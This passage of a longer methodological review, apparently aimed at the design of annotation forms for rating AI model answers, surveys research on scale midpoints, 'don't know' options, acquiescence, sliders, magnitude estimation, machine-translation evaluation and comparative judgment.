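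This is reasonable evidence against laziness as the main cause, but it has two weaknesses. Interest was self-reported, and people who hide their ignorance may also exaggerate their interest. On the follow-up question, people with a slight leaning could also save effort by saying they had no opinion instead of working out which way they leaned.

Sturgis and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which Neil Malhotra, Jon Krosnick and Randall Thomas tested the satisficing explanation in another way, by asking people who had chosen the midpoint whether they leaned to one side. If these people had been hiding real opinions to save effort, taking their leanings into account should have made their answers better at predicting other measures, but it did not help significantly. The researchers concluded that these people belonged at the midpoint, although the result would be much the same if they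 had no opinion.

Sturgis and colleagues deliberately chose obscure issues and expect fewer hidden "don't knows" on familiar ones. An annotator who rates an explanation of tax law may be in much the same position as their respondents, but one who rates whether an answer is polite probably isn't.

### What the middle label means to people

*Neither agree nor disagree* (Kankaraš and Capecchi, 2024) describes a study in which Nadler and colleagues asked people how they interpreted the midpoint. The most common readings were "no opinion", "don't care", "unsure" and "neutral". People also chose "neither" on a five-point scale more often than they chose a "no opinion" option next to a four-point scale. Nadler and colleagues suggest that the midpoint seemed more socially acceptable. In personality questionnaires, people also use the midpoint to mean "it depends".

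A more precise label might narrow how people interpret the middle option. Höhne and Krebs (2020), in *Mismatching middle options*, explain that "neither/nor" suggests indifference, while "partly/partly" suggests mixed feelings. They asked 1,641 people in Germany how far they agreed with five statements about ambition and competition, and labelled the middle option either "agree moderately" or "partly/partly". The share choosing the middle option differed significantly on only one statement, where it was 41% with "agree moderately" and 36% with "partly/partly". Reliability was almost identical, at 0.80 and 0.81.

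This suggests people pay little attention to small differences between middle labels. But the experiment did not include a "neither/nor" label, and nearly everyone knows whether they like competition. Labels may matter more when some people have no opinion.

### Leaving the midpoint out

Removing the midpoint forces people who really are in the middle to take a side. Kankaraš and Capecchi tested the effect on 12 personality scales by giving 2,970 people in the United States and Britain either five options or the same options without the midpoint. Cronbach's alpha averaged 0.83 with the midpoint and 0.82 without it. A single underlying trait could explain an average of 39.3% of the variance with the midpoint and 36.4% without it. The gains from including the midpoint are small, and some of them may come from having five options instead of four rather than from the meaning of the middle option.

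Another 1,606 people answered some of the scales both with and without a midpoint. When the midpoint was missing, more than 90% of the people who had chosen it chose plain "agree" or "disagree" rather than a "strongly" option, as we would expect of people with moderate views. On scales where most people's answers leaned one way, theirs tended to lean that way too instead of splitting evenly. If most model answers get good ratings, annotators without a midpoint might similarly record a neutral opinion as mild approval.

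Kankaraš and Capecchi concluded that most people used the midpoint properly, whereas Sturgis and colleagues found that most did not. The results probably differ because people know something about their own personality and very little about the European Commission. Even in the personality data, the midpoint worked worst on the scales for honesty and agreeableness, where a truthful answer could be embarrassing.

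Sturgis and colleagues also cite analyses by the sociologist Duane Alwin. In these, three-point scales were less reliable than two-point ones, perhaps because the midpoint is ambiguous, but five-point scales were about as reliable as four-point ones. Overall, the evidence modestly favors keeping the midpoint on a five-point scale. Sturgis and colleagues also recommend keeping it, because a minority of the people who choose it are genuinely neutral.

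### "Don't know" as an honest answer or an easy exit

One way to keep people without opinions from choosing the midpoint is to offer them a "don't know" or "no opinion" option. The argument for this is that people otherwise feel pressure to invent an answer. In one of Schuman and Presser's experiments, 30% of people gave opinions on proposed laws that hardly anyone had heard of. An explicit "no opinion" option reduced this to 10% or less. A stronger method is to ask first whether people have an opinion on the subject, which typically raised the share of "don't knows" by 20 to 25 percentage points.

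But once Schuman and Presser set aside the "don't knows", the remaining answers were usually distributed much as they were without the filter. The filter did sometimes change how strongly different opinions were related, making the relationship stronger in one case and weaker in another. Kalton and Schuman therefore find no general rule about which version gives better data.

The argument against offering a "don't know" option is that people with real opinions will choose it to avoid thinking. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick and colleagues (2002) examined nine experiments from three household surveys. People with the least education were the most likely to choose the option. It was also more popular late in the questionnaire, when people answered secretly instead of aloud, and among people who put little effort into answering. Leaving the option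 out didn't make answers less consistent over time or less responsive to a deliberate change in the question. Both should have happened if many people had been inventing opinions. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that offering the option may lose some meaningful opinions without improving the data.

Satisficing explains these results better than it explains midpoint answers. Knowing less about the subject may explain why people with less education chose "don't know" more often, but it can't explain why the option became more popular as the questionnaire went on. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) reports that the view that "don't know" options invite satisficing has since become conventional wisdom, and argues that this view needs reassessing. DeCastellarnau lists the "don't know" option among the characteristics whose effect on data quality is still unclear.

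Both sides may be right about different questions. An explicit "don't know" option should remove mostly invented answers when few people know the subject, and mostly real answers when nearly everyone does.

Sturgis and colleagues tested whether offering "don't know" also draws people away from the midpoint. They asked a new sample of 2,084 people about the European Commission and GM food, and listed "don't know" on the card for a random half. On the European Commission, listing it raised "don't know" answers from 24% to 31%, but midpoint answers hardly changed, going from 25% to 24%. The extra "don't knows" came from people who would otherwise have said they were satisfied or dissatisfied. On GM food, "don't know" answers stayed at 22%, and midpoint answers went from 28% to 25%, a difference that could be due to chance. In every version, about 70% to 80% of the people who chose the midpoint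 turned out to have no opinion.

People without an opinion can therefore choose either the midpoint or one of the two sides. A "don't know" option seems to help mainly with those who would choose a side. Identifying those who choose the midpoint requires a follow-up question.

It is hard to predict which problem would be worse in annotation. Annotators usually work without an interviewer, so they may feel less need to save face. But people chose "no opinion" more readily when they answered in secret, and an annotator who is paid per item saves time by skipping the difficult ones. An annotator might also avoid "don't know" for fear of seeming unqualified.

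### Agreeing with either statement

Schuman and Presser asked some respondents whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. They asked others whether they agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. If people answered only according to their opinions, the share agreeing with the first statement would equal the share disagreeing with the second. But 59.6% agreed with the first and 43.2% disagreed with the second.

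In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) note that more than a hundred studies have found acquiescence. They list three explanations, each with some support: agreeable people may want to avoid friction, people of lower status may defer to what they take to be the researcher's view, and people who are satisficing may look only for reasons to accept a statement.

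Answers to agree/disagree questions can also be ambiguous when people answer carefully. As in the immigration example earlier, someone may disagree with a statement only because it is too mild. An annotator who strongly disagrees with "This answer is detailed" may mean either that the answer is very brief or that she is very sure of her judgment. A direct question, such as "How detailed is this answer?", with options from "not at all" to "extremely detailed", avoids both problems.

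Saris and colleagues compared the two kinds of question in four European Social Survey experiments, using the multitrait-multimethod design described earlier. In this design, quality is the share of variance in the answers that comes from the opinion itself. The table shows the range of average quality across the questions and scale lengths in each experiment.

| Topic | Countries | Direct questions | Agree/disagree or true/untrue |
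|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.18–0.40 |
| Own job | 10 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58–0.64 |
| How many immigrants to allow | 23 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.44–0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.21–0.47 |

The doctors row leaves out one question that respondents could not really answer. In the experiment on jobs, respondents rated how true a statement was instead of how much they agreed with it.

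Direct questions did better than agree/disagree questions in every experiment, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. In three of the four experiments, people answered the direct questions in the main interview and the agree/disagree questions about an hour later. One group in the third experiment answered the same direct questions both times, and the questions' average quality fell from between 0.85 and 0.89 to about 0.76, so some of the gap may come from asking the agree/disagree questions later. In the experiment on jobs, where the direct questions came second, they still did better, but by a smaller margin.

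The two wordings in the third experiment were not fully equivalent either. The direct question was whether the country should allow many, some, a few or no immigrants, while the statement was that it should allow more. Someone who wants to allow "some" could agree or disagree with "more", depending on how many she thinks are arriving now.

Earlier comparisons had mixed results, as Saris and colleagues acknowledge. DeCastellarnau cites five works in favour of direct questions, but Saris, Krosnick or Revilla wrote or co-wrote four of them, so the five works are not fully independent. The evidence still favours direct questions, and an annotation project loses almost nothing by using them. Agree/disagree questions appeal largely because one set of options fits any statement, which saves time in a long and varied questionnaire. This matters little for an annotation form that repeats the same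 few questions for every answer. The American National Election Study has also rewritten agree/disagree questions as direct ones, as Lelkes and Weiss (2015) report in *Much ado about acquiescence*.

### Why reversed statements are only a partial cure

Many researchers keep the agree/disagree format but reverse half the statements, so that agreeing raises the score on some and lowers it on others. Suppose an annotator who agrees with everything gives a 4 out of 5 to both "This answer is accurate" and "This answer contains errors". After the analyst reverses the second score to 2, her average is 3. Her tendency to agree no longer raises the score, but she now looks as if she found the answer middling. Saris and colleagues object that there is no reason to think such people belong in the middle.

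Reversed statements are also harder to answer, especially if they contain "not". Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer (2005), in an earlier version of the work, review the psychological evidence. In a 1961 experiment, people judging whether statements about numbers were true made errors on 35% of those containing "not" and on 2% of the others. In a 1918 study, people took an average of 1.7 seconds to answer a positively worded question, 3.4 seconds with one negative and 7.6 seconds with a double negative. An annotator who disagrees with "This answer is not harmful" must process a double negative.

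The direction of a statement can matter even when it contains no "not". In the experiment on doctors, one group rated statements that doctors "usually" do something, and another rated statements that they "rarely" do it. Average quality was 0.37 to 0.40 with "usually" and 0.18 to 0.20 with "rarely", excluding the question that people could not really answer.

The 2005 paper also gives an argument for reversed statements. People may acquiesce mostly when they have no opinion, and a direct question might only lead them to answer at random. Pairs of opposite statements at least help an analyst identify these people. Agreeing with both statements is a clearer warning sign than rejecting both, which was often sensible in the GPS experiment by Weijters and colleagues. A few reversed statements may therefore help check annotators, even if the ratings come from direct questions.

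### Rating an answer the annotator cannot check

Suppose a user asks how Portuguese law divides an estate between a widow and her stepchildren. The model gives a confident answer that cites an article of the civil code. A rater then answers the question "How accurate is this answer?" on a scale from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"), with 3 labeled "neither accurate nor inaccurate". The question is direct, so acquiescence is not a problem, but a 3 could mean three different things.

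An annotator who knows Portuguese law might give a 3 because the whole answer is roughly right but imprecise. This mediocre answer belongs in the middle of the scale. Another might give a 3 to a mixed answer, in which the shares are right but the cited article doesn't exist, as a compromise between a 5 for one claim and a 1 for the other. A third annotator, who doesn't know the law, gives a 3 because she cannot tell whether the answer is right. Her rating contains no information about the answer's accuracy, but the analyst will treat it as a measurement like the others.

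Suppose that three of ten annotators know the law and the other seven give a 3 to anything they can't judge. If the answer is invented, the three give it a 1, and the average is 2.4. If it is completely correct, they give it a 5, and the average is 3.6. The true difference is four points, but the averages differ by only 1.2.

This is worse than ordinary noise because it depends on the subject. If all ten annotators notice a mistake in an answer about boiling eggs and give it a 2, that answer scores below the invented legal answer. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to penalize false statements less when few people can check them.

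If all seven used a separate "cannot tell" option, the averages would be 1 and 5, based on the three people who knew. The seven "cannot tell" answers would also show the developer that the question needs an expert. Kalton and Schuman explain that "don't know" in an opinion poll may mean the respondent truly has no opinion, whereas a factual question has an answer even if the respondent can't supply it. "Cannot tell" therefore reflects a gap in the annotator's knowledge, which someone else may be able to fill.

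The results from Sturgis and colleagues suggest that many annotators would still choose 3 with this option on the form. A follow-up question for everyone who gives a 3 would distinguish its different meanings, with options such as "roughly right but imprecise", "right on some points and wrong on others" and "I could not tell". This would add one click, only for those ratings.

A follow-up question would miss annotators who guess, giving an answer a 4 because it sounds confident. Saris and colleagues' respondents could not really answer the question of how often doctors keep the whole truth from their patients. Even in the direct format, that question's average quality was only 0.21, so good wording does not make up for missing knowledge. To catch guessing, the form could ask annotators before they rate whether they can judge the facts.

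Some annotators would probably use that question to avoid work, as Krosnick and colleagues would predict. A developer can test for this by including answers whose facts anyone could check in a minute. An annotator who often says she can't judge those is probably not trying. Opinion surveys have no equivalent test, because a researcher can't look up whether a respondent has an opinion.

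## Experiments on sliders, lines and magnitude estimation

Some instruments ask the rater to mark a point on a line, drag a handle or write a number, often from 0 to 100, instead of choosing from a set of answer options. Supporters of these formats hope to capture differences that a five-point scale rounds away. In theory, the gains shrink quickly as scales get finer, so even small practical drawbacks could cancel them.

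### Three formats that look alike

Suppose an annotator thinks an answer is about three-quarters of the way from very poor to excellent. A visual analogue scale shows her an empty line with a label at each end, and a mark appears where she clicks. Psychologists used such lines on paper in the 1920s and measured every mark by hand, but a browser records the position automatically. A slider already has a handle on the line, which she has to press, drag and release, while a text box lets her type 75.

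Researchers often use "slider" and "line" interchangeably. In *Slider versus Likert scales*, Vollbracht, Ottenstein and colleagues (2026) call their format a slider, but the handle appears only when the person touches the line. Whether people click or drag matters more than the name.

### Missing answers, time and reliability

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Visual Analog Scales* (Couper, Tourangeau and colleagues, 2006) compared a line with ordinary buttons and typed numbers in a web survey about how far genes or environment cause various behaviours. In *Sliders for the Smart* (Funke, Reips and Thomas, 2011), 779 people rated two ideas for health products, using either seven buttons or a slider with the same seven positions.

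In *Why Semantic Differentials in Web-Based Research Should Be Made from Visual Analogue*, Funke and Reips (2012) had psychology students describe their furniture and clothes using either five buttons or a clickable line 250 pixels long. In *Exploring Slider vs. Categorical Response Formats in Web-Based Surveys*, Roster, Lucianetti and Albaum (2015) compared five-point sliders and buttons in a survey of 74 Italian managers.

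| Experiment | Format compared with buttons | Missing answers, quitting or response | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couper and colleagues | Line | More missing answers | Longer |
| Funke and colleagues | Slider | 5.1% quit, against 0.8% | 35.4 seconds, against 15.8 |
| Funke and Reips | Clickable line | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Roster and colleagues | Slider | 60% responded, against 63% | No significant difference |

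Old software may explain part of the slider's poor result in the second experiment. Funke and colleagues collected their data in 2001 with a Java program, which may have been slow to load, and they note that the line in the 2006 experiment also ran on Java. But *A Web Experiment Showing Negative Effects of Slider Scales* (Funke, 2016) again reports lower response rates and longer times with sliders, though not with clickable lines. The drop in response rates was largest on mobile devices. *Sliders, visual analogue scales, or buttons* also reports more missing answers with sliders than with buttons, and worse results from dragging than from clicking on a line.

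The title *Sliders for the Smart* refers to education. Among people without a degree, 10 of 220 quit with the slider and 2 of 231 with the buttons. Among graduates, 4 of 165 quit with the slider and 1 of 156 with the buttons, a difference that was not significant. But only five graduates quit in total, and the pattern was much the same in both groups, so these results don't show that education protects people from the problem.

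The managers' results are inconclusive because, with 35 people using the slider and 39 using the buttons, only a large difference would have been significant. The published completion times also contain an error, because the average for the buttons (4.95 minutes) is outside the reported range (0.15 to 2.00 minutes).

Many designers choose sliders to make surveys more enjoyable. Roster and colleagues describe a two-wave experiment by Sikkel, Steenbergen and Gras in which people in the first wave found dragging more pleasant and interesting than clicking. People who dragged again in the second wave rated it lower on both counts than before. An annotator with hundreds of answers to rate would presumably tire of dragging too.

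The evidence on reliability does not clearly favor lines or buttons. Funke and Reips checked whether people rated their furniture and their clothes similarly on 13 qualities, such as plainness. The correlations averaged 0.48 with lines and 0.41 with buttons, a difference just short of statistical significance. People also changed their answers about twice as often on the lines. Funke and Reips take this as a sign of care, though a line with 250 positions also leaves more to adjust than a row of five buttons.

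Vollbracht and colleagues ran the experiment closest to annotation in one respect, because their participants answered the same questions repeatedly. For three weeks, 406 people reported their mood and feelings up to four times a day on their phones, using either five points or a 101-point line. Reliability did not differ significantly by one estimate, but by another it was about 0.06 to 0.07 higher on the 101-point line for two of the three qualities measured. Validity did not differ significantly, and inconsistent answers were slightly more common on the line (2.1% against 1.1%). Overall, the 101-point line apparently did no harm here but brought little benefit.

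### Does a line measure in equal steps?

Another reason some researchers prefer lines is that marks on a line may come close to equal-step, or interval, data. Reips and Funke argue this in *Interval-level measurement with visual analogue scales in Internet-based research*. *Slider scales and web-based surveys* (2015), a reply to Roster and colleagues, argues that such data are only ordinal.

The main evidence for equal steps comes from a task with right answers, in which people show where values such as 25% or 67% lie on a line from 0 to 100%. In *Measurement error is lower for visual analogue scales than for slider scales*, Angelike and Reips (2026) repeated this task with 222 people. Those who clicked on the line missed by 2.72 points on average, and those who dragged a handle missed by 3.66. The researchers had turned off clicking on the sliders, so an ordinary slider that accepts clicks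 might do better.

This experiment tests only the mapping step, with answers known in advance, so it cannot show that annotators mean the same improvement by a move from 40 to 50 as by a move from 80 to 90. The line's gain in precision over the slider is also tiny compared with the variation in people's judgments. If an annotator's ratings of the same answer have a standard deviation of 15 points, the slider's errors raise it to about 15.7 and the line's errors raise it to about 15.4.

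Marks along the line can help people place their answers. Angelike and Reips cite work by García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana in which marks at regular intervals reduced errors, but warn that people may also favour the marked positions.

### Rounding to multiples of five

People rarely use every number on a scale from 0 to 100. DeCastellarnau reports that they form their own groups of answers, often at multiples of five. Simas (2024), in *Comparing slider scales to textboxes for survey responses*, asked Americans 15 questions with answers from 0 to 100. People gave 11.1 different answers on average with sliders and 8.0 when they typed numbers. Maineri, Bison and Luijkx (2021), in *Slider bars in multi-device web surveys*, found among students in Trento that showing the number next to the slider's handle brings some of the rounding back.

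Rounding does little harm by itself. Rounding to the nearest five adds an error with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and rounding to the nearest ten adds about 2.9. Rounding matters more when most answers are good, because an annotator who puts nearly every answer between 80 and 100 and rounds to the nearest five has only five ratings to tell those answers apart.

Simas also compared the formats on nine questions with known answers, such as what share of Democrats supported a certain bill. Typed answers were significantly less accurate on six of them. However, sliders produced higher numbers throughout the survey, so if people tended to guess too low, that upward shift alone would have made their answers more accurate.

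### The pull of the handle

People may treat the starting position of a slider's handle as a suggestion. *Where Should I Start?* describes four experiments, the largest with 3,744 people. On 101-point sliders, significantly more people answered exactly 25, 50, 75 or 100 when the handle started there. On sliders with 7 or 21 points, the starting position had no consistent effect.

Dragging can also shift answers when everyone has to move the handle from its starting position. In *Kinesthetic Properties of Response Scales Yield Different Judgments*, Brucks and Levav (2025) gave people eight-point scales on which both the slider and the buttons started at an invalid 0. The average answer was 4.75 with the slider and 4.95 with the buttons. The shift reversed when the handle started on the right, and it disappeared when people clicked on the slider instead of dragging. Brucks and Levav think people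 consider each option as the handle passes over it and stop at the first acceptable one.

The average effect across their experiments was small, at 0.15 standard deviations. *Clicks, Drags, and Whips* (Blumberg, 2025), an account of the research for Stanford's business school, gives an example in which people rated "I am bossy" at 3.77 with the slider and 4.02 with the buttons. If every rating shifts equally, the order of the answers stays the same. But on a slider that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", a handle starting on the left would probably favour A.

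A slider can also discourage people from choosing the point where its handle starts. In the 2001 data from Funke and colleagues, the handle started in the middle, and 10.5% of slider users gave the first product a middle rating, compared with 15.8% of button users. Some slider users may have thought they had to move the handle. Angelike and Reips found that the starting position had no effect on accuracy, but their participants knew where they were supposed to put the handle. The starting position presumably has more effect when people are unsure of their answer.

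### Why an untouched handle is ambiguous

If a slider handle starts at 50 and stays there, the annotator may have judged the answer average or skipped the question. Funke and colleagues' software recorded a middle answer in both cases. Suppose one annotator in ten skips each question, and the rest rate a good answer 90 and a poor one 20. The average ratings become 86 and 23, so the gap shrinks from 70 points to 63.

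Requiring people to move the handle is an awkward fix because, as the market-research publication Greenbook points out, anyone who wants the starting value must drag the handle away and back again. Moving the handle by accident also causes problems. As an attention check, Simas told people to leave one question unanswered. With a text box, 90% did so, but only 60% left the slider at its starting point. Many of the others recorded a 0, perhaps because they had touched the slider and could not undo it. Counting those zeros as correct raises the slider figure to 78%.

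The better solution is a line with no handle until the annotator clicks. *Where Should I Start?* found more missing answers with this design on 101-point scales, but the developer can see which answers are missing. The form can also ask for an answer before the annotator moves on, as long as it has a separate "cannot tell" button. Roster and colleagues likewise recommend a "don't know" option for sliders when a question requires knowledge.

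### How magnitude estimation works

All these formats have a maximum score, so an annotator who gives one answer 98 out of 100 has almost no room to score the next one higher if it is far better. In the 1950s, S. S. Stevens popularized magnitude estimation, a method without this limit, to measure how strong lights, sounds and other stimuli seem to people.

The researcher presents a reference stimulus, such as a tone, and gives it a number, say 10. The researcher then asks participants to give other stimuli numbers in proportion to that one. A tone that seems twice as loud should get 20, and one that seems half as loud should get 5. Participants can use fractions, and there is no upper limit.

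Next, the researcher takes the logarithm of each estimate, which turns equal ratios into equal distances. Suppose the reference is 100, and one person gives a tone 50 while another gives it 200. One person judged the tone half as loud as the reference and the other judged it twice as loud, so the two judgments should cancel. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 100, while the ordinary average is 125, which suggests that the tone is louder than the reference.

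The last step is to plot the logarithm of the estimates against the logarithm of the physical intensity. Stevens found that the points fell roughly on a straight line for many senses:

log ψ = log k + n log φ

Here φ is the physical intensity, ψ is the perceived strength, k depends on the units, and n is the slope. Without the logarithms, this becomes Stevens's power law:

ψ = kφⁿ

The exponent n differs between senses. For line length it is about 1, so a line twice as long looks twice as long. For loudness it is about 0.3 when φ is the sound's intensity, so a sound needs about ten times the intensity to seem twice as loud. For electric shock it is about 3.5, so doubling the current makes the shock feel about eleven times as strong.

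### From loudness to grammar

Linguists ask people how acceptable sentences sound, and in 1996 Ellen Bard, Dan Robertson and Antonella Sorace proposed using magnitude estimation for this. If a researcher gives the reference sentence "She explained him the rules" a score of 100, a reader who finds "She explained the rules to him" twice as acceptable would give it 200. Bard and her colleagues argued that short scales restrict people to fewer distinctions than they can make.

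A sentence has no physical intensity to compare the estimates with, so the researchers used another of Stevens's checks. People judged acceptability both with numbers and by drawing lines of different lengths, and the two sets of judgments agreed closely. This is good evidence that people were expressing a stable opinion, but weaker evidence that they were judging ratios, because someone who treats both formats as ordinary rating scales could produce the same agreement.

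Two papers in 2011 tested the main claims made for magnitude estimation. In one, Thomas Weskott and Gisbert Fanselow compared it with yes/no judgments and a seven-point scale on German sentences, measuring how much of the variation in people's answers came from the grammatical differences built into the sentences. Magnitude estimation was no more informative than the simpler formats, and it was prone to extra variation unrelated to those differences, apparently because people could choose any number.

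Jon Sprouse tested whether people judge acceptability in ratios. If they do, the order of two steps should not matter. Choosing something three times as acceptable as the reference, and then something twice as acceptable as that, should lead to the same level of acceptability as doubling first and tripling second. Sprouse found that the order did matter.

A likely reason is that acceptability has no clear zero. A length of 20 centimetres is twice 10 because length has a true zero, but 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C. Nobody knows what a sentence with no acceptability would be, or an answer with no helpfulness. DeCastellarnau's review adds that rating in proportion to a standard may be more work than giving an absolute rating, and that the standard has to be something everyone knows and can tell apart from zero.

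Sprouse's result removes the main reason for preferring magnitude estimation to a seven-point scale, but the estimates still have value. People may be using the reference as a fixed point and placing other sentences above or below it, which still gives usable ratings. In 2017 Sprouse and Diogo Almeida compared four formats on 50 contrasts between sentences and found that choosing the better of two sentences was the most sensitive way to detect a difference.

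### RankME and other ratings of generated text

Researchers who evaluate computer-written text took up magnitude estimation after these criticisms. Jekaterina Novikova, Ondřej Dušek and Verena Rieser introduced the RankME method in 2018 and tested it on short descriptions of restaurants. Annotators saw several systems' descriptions of the same restaurant side by side and scored each in proportion to a reference text. Their ratings were more consistent than those from conventional methods.

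RankME changed several things at once, so the improvement may have had little to do with ratios. An annotator who sees competing texts together can keep the scores in order even if she doesn't know what "twice as natural" means. Novikova and her colleagues also used the scores to rank the systems. A ranking depends only on the order of the texts, so Sprouse's objection would not invalidate it.

### What happened to the 0 to 100 scale in machine translation

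The annual evaluation campaign now run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has tried most of these formats. In 2006 and 2007, its judges rated translations for fluency and adequacy on five-point scales. The organizers then had judges rank up to five translations at a time instead.

In 2013 Yvette Graham, Timothy Baldwin, Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel proposed a continuous scale, which became known as direct assessment. The annotator usually sees a translation next to a correct one and marks on a slider from 0 to 100 how much she agrees that the first adequately expresses the meaning of the second. Agree/disagree questions like this one did badly in surveys of people's opinions.

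Graham and her colleagues also used the fine scale to screen workers. They mixed in deliberately damaged copies of translations, ran a statistical test on each worker's scores, and discarded the ratings of any worker who did not reliably score the damaged copies lower. This screening raised workers' agreement with themselves by up to 0.101 on the kappa scale, and agreement between workers rose by up to 0.144 when the researchers also standardized each worker's scores. These gains came from the screening and standardization, so they don't show that a 100-point scale is better than a seven-point one for a careful annotator. WMT made direct assessment its official method in 2017.

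As translation systems improved, the method began to fail. Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators mark every error in translations from the 2020 campaign, with the surrounding text in view. They used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which typically deducts five points for a major error and one for a minor error. The resulting ranking of systems differed substantially from the one based on crowd workers' ratings. The professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones, while the crowd workers had largely missed the difference.

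Marking and classifying every error, as MQM requires, is slow and needs experts. In 2024 Tom Kocmi and colleagues proposed a compromise called error span annotation. The annotator highlights each faulty passage, marks it as minor or major, and only then gives the text a score from 0 to 100. In an English-to-German test on 12 systems and one human translation, the method matched the quality of MQM and took less time. WMT adopted it that year. In 2025 the campaign used error span annotation with professional annotators for all but two of the human-evaluated language pairs, and MQM for those two.

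The campaign therefore kept the 0 to 100 scale but had annotators highlight errors before scoring. An annotator who has just highlighted a wrong dosage is unlikely to forget it when she chooses a number. Freitag's comparison changed the annotators, the context and the task together, so it cannot show how much of the old method's failure was due to the slider. The campaign's solution still suggests that making annotators look for errors was more useful than changing the number of points on the scale.

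## Comparative judgment in school assessment

Some schools assess writing by comparative judgment. A teacher reads two pieces of work and chooses the better one overall, without awarding points. A statistical model then turns many such choices into a score for each piece. In the machine translation campaign, by contrast, annotators marked errors before scoring.

British exam boards have used comparisons since 1996 to check that different exams set the same standard. In 2004 the assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt proposed that they replace marking. No More Marking, a company that runs such assessments, says over 1,400 schools use the method. An *Editorial* (2022) in the research journal of a Cambridge exam board mentions logistical problems with using it for high-stakes exams and doubts about whether the public would accept the results.

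### One set of geography essays

In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) had 23 teachers and examiners judge 564 exam essays on river flooding, none longer than two pages. The judges worked online over fifteen days. They had two general statements of what matters in geography instead of a mark scheme.

The judges made 3,519 judgments, or about 153 each. Each judgment compared two essays, and each essay appeared in about 12 comparisons. Comparing every possible pair would have taken 158,766 judgments. The median judgment took 133 seconds, though one judge typically took 53 seconds and another 492.

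The scores had a reported reliability of 0.97, based on 12 judgments of each essay. In an earlier study of a similar question, the correlation between two examiners' marks was 0.59, but this is the reliability of a single mark. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of 12 such marks would have a reliability of about 0.95, nearly as high.

### How adaptive pairing works

The geography exercise used adaptive comparative judgment, which Pollitt described in 2012. The software starts with random pairs because it has no results yet. In the next two rounds, it pairs essays that have won equally often, as in a Swiss chess tournament. It can then fit the model and give each essay a provisional score. From the fourth round on, it pairs essays whose scores are within a set distance of each other, collects the judges' choices, updates the scores and repeats the process.

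The aim is to avoid wasting judgments on very unequal pairs. From the fourth round, the software also saved reading time by keeping one essay from each pair and replacing only the other. However, a judge may carry over an impression of the essay that stays, which would violate the model's assumption that judgments are independent.

### Why the reliability figure is too high

The usual reliability statistic for comparative judgment is scale separation reliability:

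SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD is the standard deviation of the estimated scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. Anything that spreads the scores out without increasing the estimated errors raises the reliability estimate.

Suppose 16 essays are equally good and the judges choose at random. After four rounds, about one essay will have four wins by luck, whether the pairing is random or adaptive. Adaptive pairing gives that essay a higher score, because it faces opponents that have won as often as it has, rather than opponents with ordinary records, and the model gives more credit for beating them. Unlucky essays get lower scores in the same way. Adaptive pairing rarely matches lucky essays with unlucky ones, so few judgments can correct the gap.

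In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) simulated the method with random data and got reliabilities above 0.8, when the correct value was zero.

Tom Bramley and Sylvia Vitello then tested with real examiners how much adaptive pairing inflates reliability. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (Benton and Gallacher, 2018) describes the design, in which separate groups of examiners judged the same 150 English essays, one group with adaptive pairs and the other with random ones. The adaptive exercise had a reported reliability of 0.97. Bramley and Vitello also collected comparisons of every possible pair within a subset of the essays, and used these to correct the figure to 0.84. Random pairing gave 0.72, but its scores correlated slightly better with outside measures. Adaptive pairing may therefore have had some real benefit,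 though much less than the original 0.97 suggested.

The geography scores look inflated too. Their standard deviation was 4.96 on the model's log-odds scale, so an essay one standard deviation above average would beat an average essay more than 99% of the time. That is hard to believe of essays that examiners find so difficult to mark consistently. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, give 1.5 to 3.5 as the typical range for this standard deviation. They also reanalysed 101 comparison exercises. Among those with fewer than 52 comparisons per item, reliability averaged 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it.

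Pollitt defended the method in 2015 with simulations. Bramley and Vitello object that he based the simulated spread of true quality on earlier adaptive exercises, where the spread was probably already inflated. RM Compare sells adaptive software and still pairs work adaptively, but its page *Adaptivity* refers readers to a 2018 paper on the bias by Camila Rangel-Smith and Declan Lynch.

The simplest fix is to pair items at random, as many researchers now do. Another is to compare new work only with reference pieces whose scores are already fixed, so that a new piece's lucky wins can't raise its opponents' scores. A developer who wants to choose pairs of model answers adaptively could also set aside some random pairs and check how well the scores predict judges' choices on them.

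Adaptive pairing also gives people more pairs that are similar in quality. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, note that this may affect the quality of the judgments. The risk could be greater for paid annotators, since difficult tasks encourage satisficing.

### How many comparisons a score needs

In 2019, San Verhavert and colleagues pooled 49 exercises that did not use adaptive pairing. Each piece of work had to appear in 10 to 14 comparisons to reach a reliability of 0.70, and in 26 to 37 to reach 0.90. Kinnear and colleagues consider a total of ten comparisons per item generally sufficient. Each comparison involves two items, so each item appears in about twenty. They also cite simulations by Elise Crompvoets and colleagues, who recommend at least 41 appearances per item to estimate the reliability itself accurately.

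The table shows this advice applied to 100 model answers to the same request, assuming each judgment takes 133 seconds, as it did in the geography exercise.

| Goal | Appearances per answer | Total comparisons | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of 0.70 | 10–14 | 500–700 | 18–26 hours |
| General advice from Kinnear and colleagues | 20 | 1,000 | 37 hours |
| Reliability of 0.90 | 26–37 | 1,300–1,850 | 48–68 hours |
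| Accurate estimate of reliability | 41 | 2,050 | 76 hours |

Reward-model training typically compares each answer only once, far below these numbers. The advice applies more directly to a developer who needs dependable scores for particular answers, such as those in a fixed test set.

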